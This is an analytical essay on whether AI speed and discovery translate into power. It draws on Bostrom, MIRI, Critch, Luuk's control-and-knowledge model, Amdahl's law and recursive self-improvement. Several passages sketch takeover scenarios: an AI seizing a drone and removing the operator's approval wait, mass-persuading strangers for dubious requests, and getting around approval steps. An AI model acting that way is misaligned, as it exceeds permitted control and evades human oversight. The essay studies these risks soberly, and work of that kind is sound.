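Tao told Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. A proof that came from such a connection would seem to support the intuition that a machine with everything in memory can make great discoveries by connecting known facts. But the central connection in Alpöge's proof was not new.

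André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for polynomials in the 1940s. Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler proof of an important case, and Alpöge describes his own argument as a descendant of Stepanov's. Stepanov's method relies on counting zeros. A polynomial of degree 10 has at most ten zeros, and if each one counts three times (has multiplicity three), it has at most three different zeros. So if someone can build a low-degree polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every point of interest, there cannot be many such points.

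Number theorists had wanted for decades to do the same for the whole numbers, but they had nothing that could play the role of multiplicity there. Any system that connects known facts could have suggested trying Stepanov's method on the whole numbers, which experts had already thought of.

Alpöge says the missing piece came from a long chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift adds roughly one more unit of multiplicity. For a sum over the prime powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million would take a thousand lifts. Combining theta lifts with Stepanov's idea is certainly association, but making the combination work took an enormous amount of reasoning in which every step depended on earlier ones.

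Connecting known facts accounts for more of the work in some cases than in others. Problem 124 required little beyond connecting the statement to Brown's criterion. In problem 1196 and Schmitt's problem, the models had to pick a tool from a neighbouring area and then carry out a proof with it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the broad analogy was common knowledge and most of the work came after it. These examples are few and hand-picked, but they suggest that association accounts for less of the achievement as the problems get harder.

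People also supplied some of the connections. Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Few people could have given that guidance. How much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes result is disputed. Alpöge had been working on the problem with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer by the route the two of them were already following. Some critics allege that OpenAI used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. OpenAI does say that it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close, and it is valuable to know that a problem is close to being solved. Money also helped, as OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and ran 10,000 AI agents on the task.

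### Why mathematics may be a special case

A mathematician who gets a thousand false proofs for each true one can check them all with Lean, but only if they are written in Lean. The many AI results since September have also left people with thousands of pages to read. Still, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of 17 million lines in a day, they removed most of the doubt about it. In medicine, that would have required years of trials, and even a twelve-week trial of fish oil can't be run in an afternoon. As King points out, mathematicians establish claims by proof, while other scientists need physical experiments.

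The second difference is that a chain of inference can be much longer in mathematics than in medicine before it becomes unreliable. People can build on a proved theorem with almost complete confidence, so an argument of ten thousand steps can be as safe as an argument of two. Links in the medical literature are less certain. If each link has an 80% chance of being right, and the links are independent, a chain of two has a 64% chance of being right and a chain of ten has about an 11% chance. A machine that connects facts in medicine would therefore have to test its conclusions much earlier than one that connects theorems.

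For a field between these two, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied which kind of training data helps a model make correct guesses that go beyond it. Their answer starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule. If a birdwatcher has recorded 200 sightings and 30 of them are of species she has seen exactly once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 30 in 200, or 15%. Many one-off sightings suggest that there is still a lot she hasn't seen.

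Facts that occur exactly once in the training data, which the researchers call monofacts, correspond to the one-off birds. Kalai and Vempala had earlier used the share of monofacts in the data to show that a model whose probabilities match its data must sometimes make false statements. Uzunoglu and colleagues added a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. Some of a model's guesses there are discoveries and others are falsehoods. If the average frontier guess has a probability γ of being true, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.1, a model makes nine false statements for each discovery.

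They then proved limits on how much probability a model can be expected to give to discoveries. Apart from some error terms, this amount lies between α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ. Here μ is the share of monofacts, α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a frontier statement is true, and ρ is the fraction of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier and are almost certainly false. If μ is 0.2, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, discoveries would get between 1% and 10% of the probability. Both limits rise in proportion to μ.

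To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to propose the chemical formula of a material. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a materials database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. The training sets all had the same number of examples, but the share with a one-off combination of elements ranged from none to all. In a second set of experiments, the researchers asked the models to find a single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given level of activity in three types of cell.

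In both fields and for both models, the number of correct answers rose with the share of one-off examples. In one series with the OpenAI model, which had 16 attempts at each material, the success rate rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. More reasoning before each answer raised the success rates, but the trend remained. It also persisted when the researchers kept the number of different element combinations fixed, so variety alone does not explain it. The trend disappeared when they trained the model on the same examples three or five times.

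Training in one field hardly carried over to the other. A model trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, however many one-off sequences it had seen. The DNA examples helped only when the model also had materials examples. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine could learn to make discoveries in every field by reading about all of them, though it comes from small models and only two fields.

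As the share of one-off examples went up, the models produced more correct new formulas and also more wrong ones for unseen materials from the same version of the database as the training data. For the later materials, almost everything the models proposed was new to them regardless of that share, but a larger proportion of it was correct as the share rose.

The researchers' test is easier than real discovery in one respect, because the model received the elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal's geometry with the elements removed. With only the elements, the 27.8% fell to 13.9%. Even with all the help, the model made about 58 guesses for each material it got right. The researchers could pick out the correct guesses because the database already listed those materials, but a chemist looking for an unrecorded material has no such list. The researchers could also have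 missed some good answers, since a different formula may have the desired properties.

### From a theorem to power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, took the Riemann proof as a sign of danger. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The two views overlap, since programming is one of the fields that worry Yudkowsky. They differ mainly on how many important problems have answers that a computer can test quickly. Swanson's hypothesis was also testable, but the test involved patients taking capsules for three months.

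Even a great discovery may give little power to whoever makes it. Hundreds of papers and books had already worked out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and most mathematicians assumed it was. Before the proof in November 2026, an engineer could already use those consequences at a small risk of being wrong, and the proof removed that risk. The proof's methods may turn out to be worth more than the theorem, but the argument is still too long and rough for anyone to know.

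A much smaller discovery can matter more to someone who wants to act on it. Suppose a model notices that one part of a program is safe only if its input is short, while another part lets strangers send input of any length. Each fact is visible in the published code, and together they may give an attacker control of the computer. The attacker can run the program on his own machine and see within seconds whether the attack works, without needing a clinical trial.

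## What a faster thinker gains and what holds it back

An attacker who can test each idea on his own machine within seconds gains a lot from thinking faster. Faster thinking would have been of very little help to the doctors who gave Raynaud's patients fish oil for twelve weeks, because the capsules would have taken just as long to work.

Bostrom's book describes a speed superintelligence as a human-like mind that runs much faster. It also describes a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, includes both. A speed superintelligence need not have any ideas that a person couldn't have with enough time.

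Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he writes that at 10,000 times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. He also writes that the 10,000-fold mind would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, although 75 minutes is closer, since a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. A four-hour afternoon would give this mind 40,000 hours of thought, which should be enough for a thesis in philosophy. A thesis on growing barley would still take at least a summer, because the barley would grow at its normal speed.

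### Ticks and thoughts

Bostrom's large numbers come from comparing the parts of brains and computers. If a neuron fires 100 times a second and a computer chip runs at a billion cycles a second, the chip is ten million times as fast. *Superintelligence 5* gives the same ratio and says that electronic parts can communicate about two million times as fast as neurons. In a footnote that appears in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, Bostrom concludes that a speed-up of at least a millionfold is physically possible. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions or billions of times faster.

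Physics leaves a lot of room for faster thinking. Sandberg (2018) describes a quantum limit on how quickly a system can move from one distinguishable state to another. Under this limit, a system with an average energy of one joule could change state up to about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> times a second. Heat and wiring will limit engineers to far lower speeds.

A chip that runs a billion cycles a second is ten million times as fast as a neuron that fires 100 times a second. That ratio would apply to thinking speed only if brain and chip needed the same number of successive steps for each thought, and nobody has shown that they do. The neuron fires 50 times in half a second, so whatever a person works out in that time takes roughly 50 firings in a row, with billions of neurons working side by side. If a program needs a billion cycles in a row to work out the same thing, the chip takes a full second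 and the person finishes first.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected nearly a century of measurements of how much information people handle in tasks such as typing, memorising and playing video games. The typical rate was about ten bits a second, where one bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. The rate includes only information that makes a difference to the task. In typing, that means which key someone presses, but not how hard they press it (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026).

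An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving offers a test that doesn't depend on finger speed, because solvers study the cube before they turn it. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's other figures range from about 5 to 50, so ten is only a rough figure, and it leaves out what the body does without attention, such as keeping its balance on a bus.

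Their survey also shows that the speed of a part can be a poor guide to the speed of the whole. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones of one eye together about 1.6 billion. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about ten, as much as the entire person. Zheng and Meister call the gap between the senses and behaviour unexplained. Estimating how fast a person thinks from the capacity of one eye would give an answer wrong by a factor of more than a hundred million, which is a good reason not to estimate how fast an AI thinks from the speed of its chip.

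Today's chatbots commonly write a few dozen to a few hundred words a second, depending on the model and the hardware. At 100 words a second, a chatbot is 50 times as fast as the expert typist and produces about 500 bits a second, again counting one bit per character. A chip running at a billion cycles a second goes through ten million cycles for each of those words, so producing the word uses up nearly all of the ten-million-fold advantage.

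Writing speed is an imperfect measure of thinking speed. A model that has to write out 50 words of reasoning may finish at the same time as a typist who needs only a moment's thought, but far ahead of one who needs an hour with a pencil. For current systems, a speed advantage of dozens or hundreds of times is therefore easier to defend than one of millions. The advantage could grow, and Zheng and Meister expect machines to reach thousands of bits a second.

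### What saved time is worth

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom overstated the importance of speed. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book, Davis wrote, "All that running faster does is to save you time." If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can do, provided someone will wait ten times as long.

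Davis objected to the claim that anyone with a machine of human intelligence could get a superintelligence just by making it faster and bigger, arguing that we don't know how speed and memory relate to the quality of thought. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse. The elephant has a much larger brain but doesn't rule over mice.

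MIRI answered that saving time is exactly the ability that worries Bostrom. If a small community of AI scientists could interpret what they sense and assess hypotheses a million times faster than people, but had no other advantage, they could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months. On this view the elephant example is weak evidence, because no two animals differ by anything like a factor of a million.

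Davis is right about what a machine can do eventually. A proof that takes ten years is as good as one that takes a year, if nobody else is working on the problem. But a computer that needs three days to forecast tomorrow's weather can't forecast it. Speed also matters in contests. According to Zheng and Meister, programs may play the computer game StarCraft against people in tournaments only if the organisers slow them to a rate of actions that a person can sustain. The organisers would have no reason for the rule if speed only saved time. The size of the difference matters too. Waiting ten times as long may be bearable, but a machine that is a million times slower than another needs more than a century to match one hour of the faster one's work.

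*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* illustrates the competitive advantage of speed by imagining a company whose employees drink a potion that lets them do the same work ten times faster. It argues that the company would take over the world unless a rival got the recipe. That conclusion seems hasty. Although the potion speeds up physical work as well as thought, the staff would still have to wait for deliveries, courts and customers.

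MIRI's number has the same weakness, since it counts a year of thought as a year of progress. MIRI supports the number by arguing that a person who travelled a thousand years back with all of today's knowledge and technology could conceivably come to dominate that age. But the traveller brings the results of a thousand years of experiments, while the fast scientists start with the same results as everyone else. MIRI concedes in a footnote that if a breakthrough needs a massive particle accelerator, building it may hold the AI back more than its thinking speed does. People would then find it easier to monitor the AI's progress.

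Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has argued for about twelve years that AI could destroy humanity, uses slow-motion video to argue that speed matters. He shows footage of people at a railway station who hardly seem to move, and asks viewers to imagine machines that decide and act ten million times faster than we do. Such a machine could do in one second what would take us nearly four months. Critch tried the argument on about thirty people and showed half of them the video. His informal impression was that those who saw it spent longer coming up with dangers of their own. One reader calculated from the frame rates that the footage was only about 26 times slower than life.

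Other readers objected that an AI that decides faster does not necessarily act faster. One gave the example of an AI taking over a military drone that normally waits for a human operator's approval before firing. The AI removes that wait, but the drone still has to fly to its target. Flying 100 times as fast would take about 10,000 times the kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Critch had conceded that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to be dangerous, though he thinks it matters a great deal in many scenarios. His critics mostly accepted that, and the remaining disagreement was about how much of what happens in the world is limited by physical movement rather than by the time it takes to decide.

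### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of disagreement. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If that part originally takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes *S* times as fast:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If a 100-hour job is half thinking and half waiting for other people, thinking a million times faster cuts the 50 hours of thinking to less than a fifth of a second. The 50 hours of waiting remain, so the job gets done only twice as fast. If the job is 99% thinking, one hour of waiting remains and the job gets done about 100 times as fast.

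Most of that gain comes from the first increases in speed. When thought is 100 times faster, the job that is 99% thought goes about 50 times as fast. Making thought another 10,000 times faster only doubles that. For most jobs, then, it hardly matters whether Bostrom's factor of a million is realistic, because a factor of a few hundred would bring nearly all the benefit.

Under the same law, the millionfold speed-up in MIRI's picture would be cut by more than half if waiting took up more than about a millionth of the original work. To stay within that limit, a scientist who works 2,000 hours a year could spend only about seven seconds of that time on anything except thought. Some mathematicians who don't teach may come fairly close.

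Amdahl's law treats the job as fixed, but a fast thinker might do it differently. A chemist who usually runs ten experiments to find a good catalyst might, after a subjective century of thought, work out which one to run first. Her thinking would then eliminate some of the waiting, which the formula doesn't account for.

### A searcher who never wastes time thinking

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, modelled how much good choices of this kind can achieve. The paper defines intelligence as skill at choosing what to test. Two systems with the same knowledge and computing budget each list the hypotheses they would try, best first. Each hypothesis that an experiment confirms adds to a list's score, and it adds more if it is near the top. The system whose lists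 score higher on average is the more intelligent one. Knowledge is what a system can read with its initial permissions, before it runs any experiments or breaks in anywhere. Control is the set of actions it can carry out, much like access.

Luuk scores intelligence, knowledge and control from 0 to 1 and adds up three routes to having an effect on the world: *IKC* + *KC* + *C*. A system with perfect intelligence and knowledge but a control score of 0.1 gets a total of 0.3. With no intelligence but the same knowledge and control, it would get 0.2. Doubling its control would double either total. The modest role of intelligence follows from the formula Luuk chose, so it is less of a finding than it looks. He calls the sum an accounting device and doesn't claim it is a measured law.

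His simulation has more to it. An agent has to work through 100 hypotheses, some of which it already knows to be true and many of which it can test only after confirming others. Most versions also include duds that lead nowhere. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would bring progress, its chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)*r*. An agent with skill β₁ therefore makes progress faster than one with skill β₂ by a factor of

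*M* = (β₁ + (1 − β₁)*r*) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂)*r*)

Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If one hypothesis in twenty is useful, *M* is 0.905/0.145, or about 6.2. If every hypothesis is useful, both agents always succeed and *M* is 1. As useful hypotheses become very rare, *M* approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

He then ran six scenarios 100 times each. The agents start with 70% of the facts in the first two scenarios and 10% in the others. The first scenario has no duds, the second has three for each real hypothesis, and the rest have nine. A test takes one unit of time in a digital field and 100 in a physical one. Two scenarios add ten points at which the agent must wait 20 units for authorisation in the digital field and 500 in the physical one. The table gives the average time each agent needed to make all the progress it could.

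| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Even an agent that always made the best available choice needed 902 units in the physical field, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk infers that intelligence can eliminate wasted tests but not the time the necessary ones take. He also sees a dilemma for people who expect an AI to become overwhelmingly powerful within days. Superior intelligence gives little advantage when the remaining steps are easy, as in the first scenario. It gives a large advantage when useful hypotheses are rare, but in physical research, finding them usually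 takes many slow tests.

The inference is sound, but the numbers mostly follow from Luuk's assumptions. He assumed that physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones, so unsurprisingly the perfect agent took about 96 times as long. The ceiling of 9 comes from his choice of 0.9 and 0.1, and nobody has measured β for a chemist or an AI. The superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast as one that picked almost entirely at random.

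Thinking speed doesn't appear in the model at all. The agents choose instantly and only tests take time, so an agent that thought a million times faster would finish no sooner. In effect the model is Amdahl's law with infinitely fast thought, and it shows what is left over. (Whether extra thinking time could raise β is a separate matter.)

Luuk says that authorisation delays hold back superintelligent agents most, which is true relative to their own speed. In the digital field, the delays made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long. But the ordinary agent lost more time, about 56 units against 41, and the superintelligent one still finished well ahead. A delay of this kind does give other people a chance to notice something and step in.

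The least realistic assumption is probably that tests never get faster. Luuk acknowledges that his simulation leaves out better instruments, which could speed up later tests. He argues that someone would first have to build and check them. That is true, but a microscope that takes two years to build can save far more than two years of testing.

### Ways around the wait

A fast thinker might avoid some experiments by simulating them. A car maker who simulates a thousand crashes and then wrecks three real cars has replaced most of the waiting with computing. This works because engineers know very well how steel bends. A simulation works out the consequences of what its programmers know or assume, so Swanson could not have used one to find out whether fish oil would help unless somebody already understood the disease well enough to program it. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, which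 physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012.

Simulations also take time. If a weather model runs for an hour on a supercomputer, a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person has to wait for what feels like more than a century. Reliable simulations can shorten research enormously, but a slow thinker with the same supercomputer gets much of the same benefit.

Running experiments in parallel has a similar limit. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand drugs at once, but a twelve-week trial still takes twelve weeks. If a project needs five such trials, and the result of each determines what to test next, running them one after another takes 60 weeks. If each trial has only two possible results, a very rich organisation could prepare for every possibility by running 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 trials at once, and have its answer in twelve weeks. With ten possible results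 per trial, it would need 11,111 trials. This approach fails if a later trial uses a substance that an earlier one produces. Parallel work can therefore save some time, but the number of trials needed rises steeply. Luuk adds that experiments on this scale need permissions and resources, which a system doesn't get by thinking fast.

Some of Critch's readers suggested a way around the slowness of people. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could hold about a thousand conversations at once and give each one a person's full attention. It could earn money in many jobs, set up companies and hire people for physical work. Each employee would still work at human speed, but the system could have ten thousand of them working on different things and would not have to meet with them one at a time.

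Contacting many people at once is particularly effective when any one of them will do. If each stranger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing to a dubious request, and they decide independently, calling 5,000 of them gives a 99% chance that at least one agrees. A human fraudster who made 20 calls a day would need most of a year. The advantage largely disappears when the system needs a particular person. If two named officers must each approve a transfer, persuading 5,000 other people doesn't help. Luuk relies on this when he argues that separating duties limits manipulation. His argument depends on whether organisations keep to such rules and whether the officers check the request themselves.

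Purely digital work is the clearest exception to the bottleneck argument, as Luuk acknowledges. A programmer can test a change in seconds, and a program that writes and tests code doesn't have to wait for a slow physical process. Digital work still involves some delays. Light needs about 37 thousandths of a second to travel from London to New York and back, which would feel like about ten hours to a mind running at a million times human speed, but less than four seconds to one running at a hundred times human speed. Large programs can take hours to test, and training a new AI model can take months. Still, a system only a hundred times faster than a person could get most of that advantage on many programming jobs.

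People can also remove delays they added themselves. Luuk warns that companies have a commercial incentive to drop approval steps because these slow their systems down. Suppose software prepares a payment in one second and a bank employee takes two hours to get round to approving it. If the bank drops the approval, payments go through about 7,200 times as fast, although the software thinks no faster than before.

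## Whether more thinking time makes a system more intelligent

Davis's remark that running faster only saves time doesn't address how the saved time is used. A student who gets three hours for an exam instead of one usually gives better answers. If extra time always improved answers in this way, a fast enough machine would in effect be more intelligent.

### A dog's thousand years

In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) doubted that more thinking time would make a mind more intelligent. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He called a mind that thinks like a person, only faster, "weakly superhuman". He thought "strong superhumanity" would take more than a higher clock speed, though he found it hard to say what.

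Most people would guess that a dog given a thousand years to think would not become much more intelligent, though nobody has tested this. The dog could learn where every rabbit in the county lives, but it couldn't write anything down for later use, and it would never ask why there were fewer rabbits than before. Vinge thought human minds were limited too, and wrote that after a few thousand years without growing, one would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person".

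His essay also contains an example in which time substitutes for intelligence. Vinge wrote that people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. But natural selection doesn't think at all, and over billions of years it turned microbes into dogs and people. It could do this because it kept whatever worked and built on it, which the dog in his thought experiment wouldn't do in its thousand years.

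Vinge's strong superhumanity is close to what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's view that the speed, collective and quality forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is good at as it stands, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. This applies only to minds capable of building them, which excludes Vinge's sped-up dog.

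### Working it out by hand

Unlike dogs, people can follow written instructions. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing analysed what a clerk with pencil, paper and a set of rules can calculate, and mathematicians came to accept that this includes everything any computer can calculate. With enough time and paper, then, a person could work through every step of any AI program, however clever. On this argument, any difference in quality between a person's thinking and an AI's is only a difference in speed.

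Suppose a language model does 100 billion multiplications for each word it writes. A clerk who needs ten seconds per multiplication would take about 32,000 years to produce one word. A clerk a million times faster would take less than twelve days, and the word would be just as good as the machine's.

But the clerk needs the model's instructions, because time alone did not give him the better method. The quality of the answer comes entirely from whoever built the model, and the clerk may not know what the word means.

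A searcher with no instructions for solving a problem could try every possible answer until one worked. But if the answer is a proof of 1,000 characters, written with 50 different symbols, there are about 10<sup>1699</sup> texts of that length to search. Working a million times faster would let the searcher cover texts only three characters longer in the same time. The search would find the proof in principle, but no speed that physics allows would let it finish. A mathematician who knows which steps are worth trying has an advantage that the searcher can't make up through speed.

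### What longer reasoning buys

Most real thinking is somewhere between the dog and the mathematician, and language models let researchers measure how much extra time helps. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and published a chart of its scores on a mathematics contest. The scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing used for reasoning doubled. If going from five minutes to ten adds four points, the next four points take another ten minutes, and the four after that take another twenty.

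Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimate how much extra computing while a model runs would match the gain from a better model. They measure quality by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many standard tests. Based on their reading of a 2023 report, one more index point is equivalent to 16 to 35% more computing. Doubling the computing would therefore be equivalent to gaining between 2.3 and 4.6 points, and multiplying it by a hundred would be equivalent to gaining 15 to 31. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so if this estimate held over that range, the older model could just about match the newer one with a hundred times the computing.

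The estimate probably doesn't hold that far. It is older than reasoning models and combines two studies of different tasks. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, most of which was used for more attempts at each puzzle. The extra computing roughly halved the number of failures, but at great expense.

How soon the gains run out depends heavily on whether the system can recognise a right answer. If each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success and a checker can confirm it, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of solving it. Without a checker, the system has to guess which of its hundred answers are right, when only about two are. If the chance per attempt is zero, as with the dog, extra attempts don't help at all.

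Newer results are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, up from 24.7% for Fable 5. According to R&D World (2026), the newer model used more tokens, the pieces of words that a model writes, to achieve these gains. But the two are different models, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from writing more. Experiments that keep the model the same, such as those on spouses' birthplaces and new materials, provide better evidence, and in those more reasoning helped.

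More thinking time improves answers, up to a point. A slow model could reach the same answers if someone waited for it. A system that becomes a thousand times faster can double its reasoning time about ten times and still answer as quickly as before. If each doubling adds a few points to its score, the total gain is large for a system that is already good at the task.

### One fast thinker or a thousand copies

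A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person completes as many steps per hour as a thousand copies of it that each think at human speed.

A system running at a thousand times normal speed and a thousand copies running at normal speed would both finish a thousand separate one-hour tasks in an hour. If the work is instead a single argument of a thousand one-hour steps, each depending on the one before, the fast system still finishes in an hour, but the copies need about six weeks of nonstop work because only one can work at a time. Copies also have to spend time telling each other what they have found. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast system can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. It considers a possible exception, that members of a group may bring different approaches, and answers that one fast system could try those approaches in turn.

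The notes give the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone ten times as fast would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at the same time would do only a bit better than one. How much the extra people help depends on the search. If everyone has to click through the same twenty pages, ten people are no faster than one. If finding the fact is a matter of luck, with the same chance every minute, ten people find it ten times sooner on average, so ten copies of a system would do as well as one running ten times as fast.

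Voting can help as well. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but five copies that always make the same mistakes are still right only 70% of the time. On the 2024 mathematics contest, OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a second program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Those attempts were almost literally the work of a thousand copies, and they did well because a contest problem is short enough for one copy to finish alone.

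The growth of human science tests the effect of adding thinkers on a much larger scale. Phil Goetz, a reader who commented on *Superintelligence 5*, counted the entries in four lists of important advances. He found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. He blamed limited attention, because each scientist can read only a small fraction of what the others publish. Other readers thought the easy discoveries had already been made. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that the first prize-winning experiment was fairly simple and that each of his own had been harder than the last.

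These explanations have different consequences for machines. A single fast mind that reads everything itself would avoid a shortage of attention, but a thousand copies reading each other's papers might not. If the easy discoveries are gone, both would have to work on hard ones. Goetz's counts are only suggestive, since they depend on who compiled the lists. Another reader doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

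In theory, then, more speed is usually better than more copies. But at present a company that wants a thousand times more thinking can rent more computers and run more copies, while nobody sells a model that runs a thousand times faster than the others. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

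### Building a successor

Much of those agents' work is research and engineering at a company that makes AI. A fast thinker that can't have better ideas than a person could spend its extra time designing a system that can. Bostrom calls this indirect reach. It is the main reason people may still worry about speed even if they doubt, like Vinge, that speeding up a dog's mind would give it human insight.

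The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities "could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The argument needs several premises:

1. The system can do the research that makes AI better, including deciding what to try.
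2. The research doesn't stall for lack of something else, such as computers for experiments or data for training.
3. The improvements make the next system better at AI research, and not only at other things.
4. Further improvements don't become harder to find faster than the systems become better at finding them.

Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably", because the second or fourth premise could fail even if machines did all the research. They also show how the third could fail. AI might become excellent at shortening programs, where a computer can test every attempt, but improve little at judging which large idea is worth a year's work. A program that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can only become twice as fast, so progress of this kind would come in a spurt and then stop.

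### How strong the feedback is

The same paper turns the premises into a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computers. The condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1.

The first number is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard, has roughly tripled each year. So has the effort that companies put into research, so the return is about 1. The second number is how much research effort grows with each index point, which nobody has measured well. The third is how strongly efficiency raises a model's ability. It is estimated at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. For the product of the three numbers to exceed 1, the second must be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per index point.

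Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the real figure. In early 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread over the 16 index points gained in between, that is 9% per point, though the fourfold figure is very likely too high. By this estimate, the feedback isn't strong enough to sustain itself, but it seems to be getting stronger.

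Feedback below the threshold can still matter. At 9%, the product is a little under 0.6, so each gain leads, roughly speaking, to another about 0.6 times as large. These gains shrink toward zero, but together they add up to about two and a half times the first gain.

The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year. If that figure replaces the tripling and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. But making engineers faster raises total research effort by less than it raises their own output, because so much of the work consists of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs.

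Anthropic's own measure, from September 2026, is the share of work AI does. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic found no area where Claude works entirely alone. A larger share of the work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. People at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), so review limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law predicts.

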